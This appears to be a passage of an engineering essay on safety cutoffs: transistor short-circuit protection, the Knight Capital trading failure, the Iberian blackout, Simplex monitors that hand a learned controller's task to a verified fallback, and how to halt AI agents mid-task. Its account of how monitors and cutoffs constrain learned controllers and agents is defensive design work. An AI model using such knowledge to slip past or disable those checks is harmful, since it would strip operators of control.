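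A cutoff must act faster for silicon carbide than for an IGBT, partly because silicon-carbide chips are smaller and store less heat. An IGBT also limits its own current more sharply. In tests by Thangam and Qi, an IGBT module rated for 800 A peaked at about 2,600 A in a short circuit, while a silicon-carbide module rated for 450 A reached almost 6,900 A. They advise starting the turn-off within 2 µs for the IGBT and within 1 µs for the silicon-carbide module.

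A transistor can also fail after the cutoff has turned it off. Yu and colleagues show a silicon-carbide MOSFET that received the turn-off signal after 9 µs of short circuit at 600 V. It was so hot that current kept leaking through it and heating it further, and it exploded 4 to 5 µs later. Even short circuits that a transistor survives gradually change its electrical properties. If a cutoff restarts the converter automatically, a faulty controller could therefore wear out the transistor through repeated short circuits, even if the cutoff stops each one in time.

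### Desaturation detection

A common way to detect a short circuit is to measure the voltage across the transistor while it is on. This voltage is normally a few volts, but in a short circuit it rises towards the full supply voltage. Engineers call this desaturation detection because an IGBT leaves its low-voltage "saturation" region when the current gets too high.

The detector sits in the gate driver, the chip that turns the transistor on and off. It sends a small current towards a capacitor, and a diode connects the capacitor to the transistor's high-voltage side. In normal operation, the current drains through the diode and the transistor, so the capacitor's voltage stays low. In a short circuit, the high voltage across the transistor blocks the diode, and the current charges the capacitor instead. When the capacitor's voltage reaches a threshold, typically 9 V in Thangam and Qi's tests,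 the driver turns the transistor off.

A healthy transistor also has a high voltage across it just after it receives the signal to turn on. The detector therefore needs a blanking time, during which it cannot trip. The time the capacitor takes to charge provides it:

blanking time = capacitance × threshold voltage / charging current.

A 50-picofarad capacitor charged at 0.5 milliamps takes 0.9 µs to reach 9 V, which sets the blanking time. Doubling the capacitance gives the transistor 1.8 µs to turn on and makes false trips less likely, but a real short circuit then lasts 0.9 µs longer. A silicon-carbide part that survives a short circuit for only 2 µs would have almost no time left to turn off. One circuit that Lyu and colleagues review measures how long the voltage takes to fall at each turn-on and uses that as the next blanking time. This shortens the wait, but it makes the cutoff's timing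 depend on how the converter has just been running.

Shunts and Hall-effect sensors can respond faster than desaturation detection. Fu and Kumar set all three to trip at 100 A in *不同 SiC MOSFET 短路保护方法的综合分析*, a comparison of protection methods for silicon-carbide MOSFETs. The shunt, a small resistor in the path of the current, responded in 0.38 µs. The Hall-effect sensor, which measures the current's magnetic field, took 0.82 µs, and desaturation detection with 1 µs of blanking took 1.55 µs. The shunt dissipated 0.4 W at 20 A, whereas desaturation detection wastes almost no power.

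Turning the transistor off too abruptly can also destroy it. When the current drops suddenly, the stray inductance of the wiring produces a voltage spike. Texas Instruments' *Shunt Based Measurements* (2025) reports a test at 400 V in which a fast turn-off produced a spike of 1,230 V across a transistor rated for 1,200 V. A larger resistor at the control terminal slowed the turn-off and reduced the spike to 860 V. Many gate drivers therefore turn the transistor off slowly after a short circuit, although the transistor then absorbs more heat.

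### The circuit sets the fastest climb

These deadlines do not depend on how the controller makes its decisions. In a step-down converter, the inductor current rises at (Vin − Vout) / L while the upper switch is closed, or at Vin / L if the output is shorted to ground. A neural network at the maximum duty cycle therefore raises the current no faster than a conventional loop that has lost its feedback.

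Engineers already design power supplies to handle a controller that sets the current too high. Basso's adapter sends its feedback signal through an optocoupler, which uses light to carry the signal across an insulating barrier. If the optocoupler fails, the feedback voltage jumps to its maximum, which would set a peak current of about 3.8 A. A fixed clamp limits the requested peak to 2.42 A, and the overshoot is the same whatever the cause.

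The worst case has to include every command the controller can give, even those a conventional controller would never give. For example, an inverter with a 400 V supply might feed a 230 V mains grid through a 200-microhenry coil. The grid voltage peaks at about 325 V. If the inverter applied 400 V in the opposite direction at that moment, the coil would have 725 V across it. The current would climb by 3.6 A per microsecond, and a 3 µs trip would allow almost 11 A of overshoot instead of 6 A.

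If a controller turns on both transistors in a pair, the coil's inductance no longer limits how fast the current rises. onsemi's *Short-Circuit Protection Circuit Design for High Power Modules* (2025) lists uncontrolled switching signals among the causes of this fault. A network that drives the transistors directly could send such signals, so it needs both a short-circuit trip and a fixed interlock that prevents the two transistors from being on together.

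When several actuators move the same part, the bound on overshoot still holds if the designer adds their speeds. For example, suppose a robot's shoulder and elbow can each move its hand at 1 metre per second, and a cutoff takes 0.1 seconds to stop the arm. A calculation for one joint gives an overshoot of 10 cm, but the hand can travel 20 cm if both joints move it in the same direction.

Stored energy is harder to account for. If the upper switch in the LTM4641's power stage sticks closed while the input is 12 V and the output is steady at 1 V, the coil carries about 30 A more than the load needs by the time the output passes 1.11 V. If a cutoff only disconnected the input, the energy stored in the coil would push the output to about 1.9 V.

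Suppose a controller first lets the output fall to zero and then holds the upper switch closed. Ignoring the load, the coil would carry almost 100 A when the output passed 1.11 V, and the output would then rise above 5 V. The limit, the delay and the supply voltage are the same in both cases. The separate limit on coil current prevents most of this build-up.

A controller can also build up energy gradually through resonance. Energy passes back and forth between a coil and a capacitor at a natural frequency, and switching in time with it adds energy on every cycle. In a 12 V step-down converter with no load and no losses, successive output peaks would reach 24 V, 48 V and 72 V. In practice, losses limit the peaks, and engineers tune conventional controllers to damp the swings. A learned controller might not damp them, so the designer has to limit the energy in each coil and capacitor, or show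 that the losses keep it low enough.

The current can also climb over many cycles even though the trip works in each one. Most converters cannot make a pulse shorter than some minimum, and Haifeng Fan describes how this can cause current runaway in a short circuit. With 400 V across 200 microhenries, a minimum pulse of 0.35 µs adds 0.7 A. If the output is shorted, the coil has perhaps 1 V across it for the rest of a 10 µs period, so the current falls by only about 0.05 A. At that rate, the current would rise by about 65 A in a millisecond. Fan's remedies are to skip pulses until the current has fallen far enough, or to lower the switching frequency. A latching trip would stop the build-up at the first pulse over the limit.

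### Outputs that do harm at once

An order to buy shares, a message or a command to delete a file may do all its harm as soon as it takes effect. A cutoff that measures the result can only prevent the next action, so the limit has to apply before the output takes effect.

For something countable, the check adds the proposed output to the running total and rejects the output if the sum would exceed the limit. This prevents overshoot, and a slow check only delays the output. The total has to include outputs that have been sent but have not yet taken effect. Otherwise, an agent limited to 100 purchases could send thousands of orders before the first one was confirmed.

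Counting outputs cannot catch a single harmful message or deletion, but an operator can gain time by making each output reversible for a while. A mail program can hold each message for a minute before sending it, and a file system can keep deleted files for 30 days, so that a person or a slower check can intervene before the harm is permanent.

### Knight Capital's missing limits

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because its software sent millions of unintended orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, traced the fault to SMARS, a program that split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings.

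SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, the company installed new code that reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that flag started Power Peg on the missed server, and it kept sending child orders without counting the shares it had already bought or sold.

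SMARS made 4 million trades from 212 parent orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million per second. At that rate, a person who took a minute to notice and stop the program would have let through about $150 million in unwanted positions.

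Knight's staff took much longer. They tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them.

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, already required limits that act before an order goes out. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject any order that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold, exceeds suitable limits on price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. The financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker must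 review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

The SEC found that Knight lacked several of these protections:

- Nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a check could have blocked child orders as soon as they exceeded the parent order. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders were complete, but did not pass this on to SMARS.
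- No firm-wide capital threshold could stop orders automatically. Some trading groups had position limits, but these left out orders that the market had not yet filled.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could block an order. At the average rate, the position would have passed this limit in less than a second.
- Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally.

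Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, worked only after trades had gone through. It had no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. Heavy trading, which the fault itself caused, also made PMON fall behind and its reports inaccurate.

Knight had controls on orders before they reached SMARS, but these could not catch an error that started inside SMARS. It also limited each order's price to within 9.5% of the market price, but this limit did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened, for use in the opening auction. A limit on order size would probably not have helped either, since the average trade was only about 100 shares.

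A threshold connected to order entry would have limited the damage even if no one knew about Power Peg. At the average rate, Knight's unwanted positions would have reached $200 million in about 80 seconds. If Knight had blocked new orders at that point, and losses had stayed in proportion to the positions, it would have lost about $14 million. The block might also have stopped legitimate customers from trading until staff cleared it, which gives a broker a reason to set the threshold high.

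Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule. The company had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

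## Whether the tripped state is safe

A cutoff can measure the right quantity and act in time but still do harm, because the state it forces may be worse than the fault. A processor is safe at zero volts, but many other machines cannot be stopped without causing harm.

After a fault, a fail-safe system stops doing its job and goes to its safe state. A fail-operational system keeps doing its job, perhaps less well, until someone can bring it to a safe state. Fail-safe equipment is usually simpler and cheaper, but it is suitable only where stopping is safe.

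### "Off" depends on the load

When a bench supply powering a circuit board trips, the board drops to zero volts and the engineer loses only a few minutes' work. But if the same supply runs the coolant pump of a laser, a trip can let the laser overheat. Whether a supply is fail-safe therefore depends on its load, which the supply's maker does not control.

A hoist motor holds its load up by producing torque, so safe torque off would drop the load. An object in free fall travels 5 cm in a tenth of a second and 1.2 m in half a second, though the inertia of the motor and gears would slow the load somewhat. Hoists therefore have a brake that is held open by an electromagnet and closed by springs when the power fails. If the brake takes a tenth of a second to grip, the drive should keep producing torque until then. If the drive has failed and can't do this, the load drops a few centimetres before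 the brake catches it.

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who may be unable to breathe, and a patient without air can suffer brain damage within minutes. A trip on high airway pressure should therefore release the pressure through a valve without stopping the machine. If the machine fails completely, a valve opens to room air so a patient who can still breathe a little can draw in air. An alarm calls the staff, who can pump air into the lungs with a hand-squeezed bag. A paralysed patient cannot breathe through the open valve, so their safety depends on someone being close by.

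An aircraft's safe state is parked on the ground, which may be hours away, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault. This takes spare channels, usually at least three computers so that two can outvote a single faulty one, because a disagreement between only two doesn't show which is wrong. Some aircraft need fail-operational control only for part of a flight. During an automatic landing, a simpler autopilot may respond to a fault by disconnecting and leaving the aircraft steady so that the pilot can take over. In thick fog the pilot may not see the runway in time, so the autopilot must be able to complete the landing after a fault.

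### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

A trip can also protect one machine but harm the system it belongs to. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in about 90 seconds. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

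*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains why the voltage rose when wind and solar plants disconnected. A transmission line behaves partly like a capacitor, which raises the voltage, and partly like a coil, which lowers it. The coil's effect grows with the square of the current, so the voltage tends to rise when a line carries less power. Reactive power is energy that flows back and forth between a grid's coils and capacitors without doing useful work, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output. When such a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power and left the lines carrying less power, and both effects raised the voltage.

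In the half hour before the blackout, the grid's voltage and frequency oscillated during two periods. Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and cutting exports. Both measures raised the voltage, though it stayed within its limits. The oscillations had pulled the voltage down, so the operators had also disconnected some reactors, which are large coils that lower it. Staff had to reconnect them by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use.

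| Time | Event | Generation lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output; smaller wind and solar units drop out for unknown reasons | About 500 and 208 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip | 727 |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip | 928 |
| 12:33:18–12:33:21 | The voltage climbs sharply and many more plants trip | Not listed separately |
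| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open | – |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France opens and the grid collapses | All remaining |

Many of these trips should not have happened under Spain's rules. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that plants on the 400 kV grid had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Bialek notes that the transmission voltage stayed below 435 kV until 12:33:18, by which time all three groups of plants had tripped. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the expert panel found at least ten disconnections that broke the requirements. Some plants had set their overvoltage thresholds too low, and some tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The panel could not establish a cause for most of the trips in the third group.

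*Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the grid operator Red Eléctrica, classes the trips at Granada, Seville and Cáceres and two at Badajoz as inappropriate, but the operator had no measurements from the connection points for several others. Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the plants. Spain's competition regulator opened an investigation into it and the large power companies in April 2026.

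Red Eléctrica's explanation of the Granada trip partly justifies the plants' response. The grid voltage there was below 418 kV, but the relay protected equipment on the plants' side of a transformer. The transformer's adjustable ratio had probably changed during the oscillations to compensate for low voltage. When the grid voltage recovered, the ratio may have changed back too slowly, leaving the voltage on the plants' side too high. If so, the relay responded to a real overvoltage and protected the equipment, although the trip made the grid's problem worse.

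The loss of 355 MW in the Granada trip raised the local grid voltage to 424 kV, an increase of at least 6 kV, or about 1 kV for every 60 MW. If each further kilovolt tripped another 60 MW of plants, the 6 kV rise would disconnect another 355 MW, which would raise the voltage by another 6 kV, and so on. This calculation is rough, because the effect of a trip varies from place to place, but it means that the safety of one plant's setting depends on how many other plants trip within the same few kilovolts.

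Load shedding, the grid's last automatic defence, was designed for a shortage of generation rather than for high voltage. When a shortage makes the frequency drop, it disconnects customers to restore the balance. It worked as designed in both countries, but customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting it pushed the voltage higher. According to Bialek, the investigation found that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. A direct-current link also kept exporting 1,000 MW to France while the grid was short of power, because operators had fixed the link's output while damping the oscillations.

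Tripping the alternating-current lines to France kept the collapse from spreading to the rest of Europe. For a power plant, it is better to stay on the grid and absorb more reactive power than to disconnect. Portugal requires this kind of voltage control from wind and solar plants above 1 MW, and none of its plants tripped before 12:33:18. The expert panel recommends voltage control for Spanish plants too, along with automatic reactor switching and checks on trip settings. A plant still needs an overvoltage trip to protect its equipment, but the threshold should leave room for the grid to recover first.

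### Data centres that left the Virginia grid

Large loads can cause the opposite problem by disconnecting together. On 10 July 2024, after a fault on a 230 kV line, equipment at data centres in northern Virginia, rather than the utility, disconnected about 1,500 MW of load from the grid. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, warns that such losses can follow faults that the grid's protection clears normally.

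A data centre's uninterruptible power supplies switch the load to batteries when the grid voltage dips. After a single brief dip, they return the load to the grid. But many count the dips, and after three within a minute they keep the load on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. NERC's *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (2025) calls this a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. It is a latching trip with a sensible rationale, since repeated dips suggest that the fault is still there.

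The power line's own protection caused the repeated dips. Many faults on overhead lines, such as those from lightning, disappear once the power is off, so circuit breakers wait briefly and then reconnect the line. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect caused another dip. The grid had six dips in 82 seconds, enough to reach the data centres' limit of three.

The backup supplies kept the servers running, but the grid suddenly lost 1,500 MW of demand while power plants were still producing for it. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that this raises the frequency, and that the voltage also rises because less power flows through the lines. Grid planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power plants but not of so much load. The frequency and voltage did not reach dangerous levels that day.

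Power Magazine argues that no individual setting was wrong. A data centre loses almost nothing by switching to batteries and a great deal if its servers go down, so a sensitive threshold makes sense for its owner. The problem arose because companies copied the same design from one campus to the next, which made the campuses trip together. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and several other states, reports another transfer of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and a larger one on a later 22 July. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, says the data centres disconnect too early.

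Data centre owners could change this by using longer delays, automatically returning loads to the grid in small steps, or choosing different settings at different sites. Each option has a drawback. A longer delay exposes the servers to a worse dip, and different settings spread out the trips only if the fault is mild enough to keep some sites below their limits.

### Handing over while the state is recoverable

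If switching off is unsafe, the cutoff needs something else to switch to. In the Simplex architecture, which Synergistic Simplex extends, the monitor switches to a verified fallback controller.

The fallback must take over while it can still reach a safe state without causing harm on the way. The states from which it can do this form its recoverable region. At each check, the monitor switches to the fallback unless the system will still be in this region at the next check, whatever the learned controller commands in the meantime.

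Consider a car driving straight towards a stationary obstacle. Its speed is v, its distance from the obstacle is d, and the fallback brakes with a constant deceleration a. The car needs a distance of v² / (2a) to stop, so the recoverable region consists of all states with

d ≥ v² / (2a).

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs 25 m. But a monitor that waits until exactly 25 m remain may act too late, because it checks only at intervals and the learned controller could accelerate before the next check. Let T be the time between checks and A the car's greatest acceleration. The learned controller may stay in charge if

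d − (vT + ½AT²) ≥ (v + AT)² / (2a).

The left side is the distance remaining after one period of full acceleration, and the right side is the distance the car would then need to stop. With a check every 0.1 seconds and an acceleration of 3 m/s², the monitor must brake once the distance falls below about 27.8 m. The extra 2.8 m corresponds to the overshoot of an overvoltage trip. If the brakes took another 0.3 seconds to grip, the car would need about 6 m more.

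If the car starts in the recoverable region, the rule keeps it there under any learned controller. Each check either confirms that the car will still be in the region at the next check or hands control to the fallback while braking can still work. The fallback then keeps the car in the region until it stops.

That conclusion depends on the value of a, the car's braking deceleration. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². A monitor set for a dry road would hand over 27.8 m from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 13 m/s, or 48 km/h. A monitor set for the wet road would hand over at about 53.5 m. If the engineer always assumes a wet road, the car avoids the crash but brakes earlier than it needs to on dry roads.

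### A neural network with a fallback controller

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built this arrangement for a Furuta pendulum. A motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a pole upright at its end, so switching off the motor would let the pole fall. The main controller was a neural network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation. The fallback set the motor command to a fixed weighted sum of the errors in the arm and pole angles and their speeds.

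The team estimated the recoverable region as an ellipsoid around the balanced position. In their notation, the state x is in the region if

xᵀPx < 1,

where P is a fixed table of 16 numbers that sets the ellipsoid's shape. They call the left side an instability index. With only one quantity, the formula would be simple. If the fallback could recover the pole from any tilt below 10 degrees, the index would be (tilt / 10)². A tilt of 5 degrees would give 0.25, and one of 10 degrees would give 1.

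The monitor checked the index every 2 milliseconds and switched to the fallback when the index reached 1. It returned control to the network only after the index fell below 0.1, which in the one-dimensional example is a tilt of about 3.2 degrees. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching, much like the half-volt gap in an undervoltage lockout.

Nesti and colleagues describe a test in which a strong push disturbed the pole and the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the pole back near upright, and the network then resumed control. They illustrate this with a single push, so the test shows that the handover can work but doesn't show how often it fails.

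The monitor also switched if the network's output arrived late. The full loop through the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds in 10,000 measurements, and the task that reads the network's output and drives the motor ran every 4 milliseconds. Because the slowest loop took nearly the full 4 milliseconds, this check is probably worth having even if the network never gives a bad command.

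Nesti and colleagues' monitor checked where the pole was but omitted the part of the switching rule that predicts where one more command could take it. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires this prediction, because a single bad command could carry the pole beyond recovery between checks. They left it out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and they never saw such a failure. To test the estimate, they simulated the fallback from points along the region's edge while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The fallback recovered every time, though they note that sampling cannot provide an absolute guarantee.

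They also applied the architecture to a small rover that drives along a corridor using a camera and lidar, replacing the ellipsoid with safety zones based on the lidar's distance readings. These zones are easier to set up when engineers cannot write equations for every dangerous situation, but they do not by themselves prove that the fallback can recover from the edge of a zone.

### Checking a plan instead of a region

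Simplex requires a verified fallback and a recoverable region calculated in advance, but no knowledge of the learned controller's internals. Calculating the region involves four variables for one pendulum and at least 60 for ten drones that must avoid one another, since each drone has a position and a velocity in three dimensions. With that many variables, calculating a useful region may not be feasible.

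Black-box Simplex avoids this calculation by checking one plan at a time. At each step, the fallback generates a sequence of commands that ends in a state the equipment can safely hold, such as a standstill. The monitor predicts the states that would result from running the learned controller's next command and then the plan. If every predicted state is safe, the command goes ahead and the monitor stores the plan. If not, the monitor discards the command and carries out the plan it stored at the previous step.

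Suppose the car on the dry road is 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and the learned controller commands full acceleration. One step later, the car would be 28.0 m away at 20.3 m/s and would need 25.8 m to stop, so the monitor allows the command and stores the plan to brake. The controller then commands full acceleration again. This time the car would end up 25.9 m away at 20.6 m/s and would need 26.5 m to stop, so the monitor rejects the command and carries out the stored plan. The car stops about 2.2 m short of the obstacle.

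The fallback can be opaque too, because the monitor checks each of its plans. A poor fallback would make the car stop more often without making it less safe. Yun and colleagues built a quadrotor filter that works similarly, though its plans have to end in a region that the researchers had already proved safe.

The guarantee now depends on the monitor's predictions covering every disturbance that could occur while the plan runs, such as wind or a wet road. Longer plans leave more time for errors to build up, so the monitor has to allow wider margins and rejects more harmless commands. The equipment must also start in a state with a valid plan, and the monitor must finish each prediction before the next command is due.

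### The fallback has to work

An overvoltage comparator needs only one measurement, one threshold and one transistor to switch, while a fallback controller needs working sensors, actuators, a processor and power until the system reaches a safe state. If any of these fails, the monitor can detect the danger correctly and there may still be no working controller to switch to.

The pendulum system shares most of this equipment between the two controllers. Nesti and colleagues ran the network and the fallback on one chip, separated by a hypervisor, which is software that divides a chip's resources between programs. The network had no direct access to the motor or the sensors, which protected the fallback from the network's software errors. But both controllers relied on the same position sensors and motor, and losing the chip's power would have disabled them both. The team chose one chip because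 separate computers add size, weight and power consumption, which matter in a small vehicle.

A fault in a fallback that rarely runs can also go unnoticed, like a broken Zener diode in a crowbar circuit. Engineers therefore have to test the fallback, and from difficult states as well as easy ones, because brakes that stop a car in time from 20 km/h may not do so from 100 km/h.

The difficulty of building a fallback depends largely on how ambitious the safe state is. A fallback that brakes a car in a straight line needs little more than speed and distance. But stopping in a live motorway lane is dangerous, so a designer might prefer the car to pull over to the hard shoulder. That fallback would have to find the lanes, avoid other cars and steer, probably using a neural network to interpret the camera images. The protection would then include the kind of component it was meant to guard against.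 The designer could keep straight-line braking as a second fallback in case pulling over failed, since it is simpler, though it leaves the car in a more dangerous place.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose AI models. The models would help interpret the surroundings and plan, and a verified controller would be ready to take over. Zheng and colleagues also recommend that a learned component report when its output is uncertain or its assumptions no longer hold. Such a report could prompt an earlier handover, but the monitor would still need to check for unreported errors itself. The paper sets out a research agenda, not a tested system.

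### An AI agent stopped halfway through a task

An operator can stop a software agent by ending its process or revoking its access key, but whatever the agent has already started may continue. An order it placed can still arrive, a program it scheduled can still run, and a furnace it turned on can stay at 800 °C.

Stopping a task partway can also leave things worse than finishing it or never starting. Suppose an agent moves $500 between two accounts by withdrawing it from one and then depositing it in the other. If a cutoff stops the agent between these steps, the money is missing from both accounts. Databases prevent this by grouping the steps into a transaction and discarding the changes if the agent stops before completing it.

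This works only for changes that the database controls. If an agent has booked a flight and stops before booking the hotel, someone has to cancel the flight, perhaps for a fee. Nobody can undo an email that the recipient has read.

The concept of a recoverable region still applies to agents. It would be the set of situations from which a fixed procedure could finish or undo the task with acceptable losses and without the agent's help. Before each action, a monitor could check that such a procedure would still exist afterwards, much as black-box Simplex checks that the car could still stop. This is harder for agents because braking works in most traffic situations, whereas someone has to write a different recovery procedure for nearly every kind of task.

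The order of the steps can make it much easier to stop an agent safely. Suppose an agent has to move 1,000 customer records to a new database. If it deletes each original as soon as it has copied it, stopping after 400 leaves neither database complete. Suppose instead that it copies all the records, checks them, switches the company's programs to the new database and deletes the old one a month later. Then a complete set of records exists at every point. The agent can stop during the copying without affecting any customer. If it stops after the switch, staff can still go back to the old database, provided they carry over any changes made since.

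Irreversible steps should come as late as possible. A person can then check the rest of the work before approving them, and if the cutoff trips before that point, someone can still undo everything done so far.

The recovery procedure also needs its own access key. If an operator stops an agent because its decisions look wrong, it makes little sense to let the same agent clean up. If the agent held the only key that could cancel its orders, revoking that key to stop the agent would also block the cleanup. Staff also need to have practised the procedure, because Knight Capital's employees spread the fault in their system while trying to stop it.

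When an agent runs equipment, the equipment's own controller can put it into a safe state. A furnace controller might require a signal from the agent every minute and start a slow, preset cooldown if none arrives. Cutting the heater's power instead could crack a ceramic tube by cooling it too fast. The controller can run the cooldown without access to the agent's plan, but someone has to choose a cooldown that suits the furnace and sample.

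A company that runs many agents could face the same problem as the data centres. If 200 agents answer customers and share one monitor, a single false alarm could send all their work to the staff at once. Separate limits for each agent would reduce this risk. But if the agents all run the same faulty model, stopping them together may be right. The company then needs enough people or a simpler system to take over the urgent work.

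## Who sets the limits and who may remove them

A cutoff gives no protection if its limit is wrong or if someone has disconnected it. An engineer can check the sensor, the timing and the safe state before the equipment first runs, but people can change the limit or switch off the cutoff at any time afterward.

### Why people remove protection

False trips are an obvious reason people bypass cutoffs. Suppose a machine's cutoff trips needlessly once a week and is needed once in ten years. The staff then deal with about 520 false trips for every real one. Someone who bypasses the cutoff avoids a stoppage every week and has about a 90% chance of not needing it in the next year, so the bypass will usually seem harmless.

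A new controller can also conflict with protection designed for the old one. The new controller and the protection may both send commands to the same brake, or the controller may run the machine in a range where the old limit registers a fault. Disconnecting the protection is quicker than redesigning it.

Trust in the software is a third reason. The maker of the Therac-25 left out hardware interlocks because it expected the software to provide the same protection. A long record without accidents strengthens this trust, even if the old hardware protection was partly responsible for that record.

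Even short bypasses can make a cutoff much less reliable. Suppose a cutoff fails one time in 1,000 when it is needed. If staff also switch it off for an hour a week, it is unavailable for another 0.6% of the time, so the chance that it fails when needed rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%. The chance is higher still if staff use the bypass during start-up or repairs, when faults are more likely.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

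On 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Volvo had equipped the car, a 2017 XC90, with a system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver of a collision ahead, and brake if the driver did not respond. The system worked whenever a person drove but switched off automatically when Uber's computer took over, so it could not correct the computer's mistakes.

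Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons for this. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between braking commands from Volvo's system and Uber's.

Uber's software could brake in an emergency, but it limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software held off braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator in the driver's seat could also take over, but the software did not alert them when the second began. Afterwards, it braked up to its limits if this could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, and never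 braked hard just to make the impact less severe.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | About 45 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classes her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | It classes her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
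| 1.2 | 43.2 | It predicts a bicycle in the car's path, steering around her is no longer possible, and action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends, the alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The software tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds without detecting that she was crossing. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

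Volvo simulated what its own system would have done in 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and direction. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 of the variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These figures may be optimistic, because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result. The NTSB also says the system could cut speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian, which would still have left the car moving at about 15 mph that night. But when Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The factory system would probably have prevented the crash or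 made it much less severe.

### Uber's account and the Board's findings

Uber told the NTSB that it added action suppression because of false alarms. If the software braked or swerved violently for a hazard that did not exist, it could cause a crash. This was a reasonable concern. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the back of the test car, though the NTSB does not attribute these to false braking.

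Uber's main safeguard in an emergency was therefore the operator. She could take over at once by braking, steering or pressing a red knob, and company rules required her to keep her hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake. But a television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

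Uber had weakened this safeguard too. In autumn 2017, it reduced the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the videos. Even so, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB warns that people monitor automation poorly, especially when it seldom fails, so a better driving system could have made the operators less reliable as a backup.

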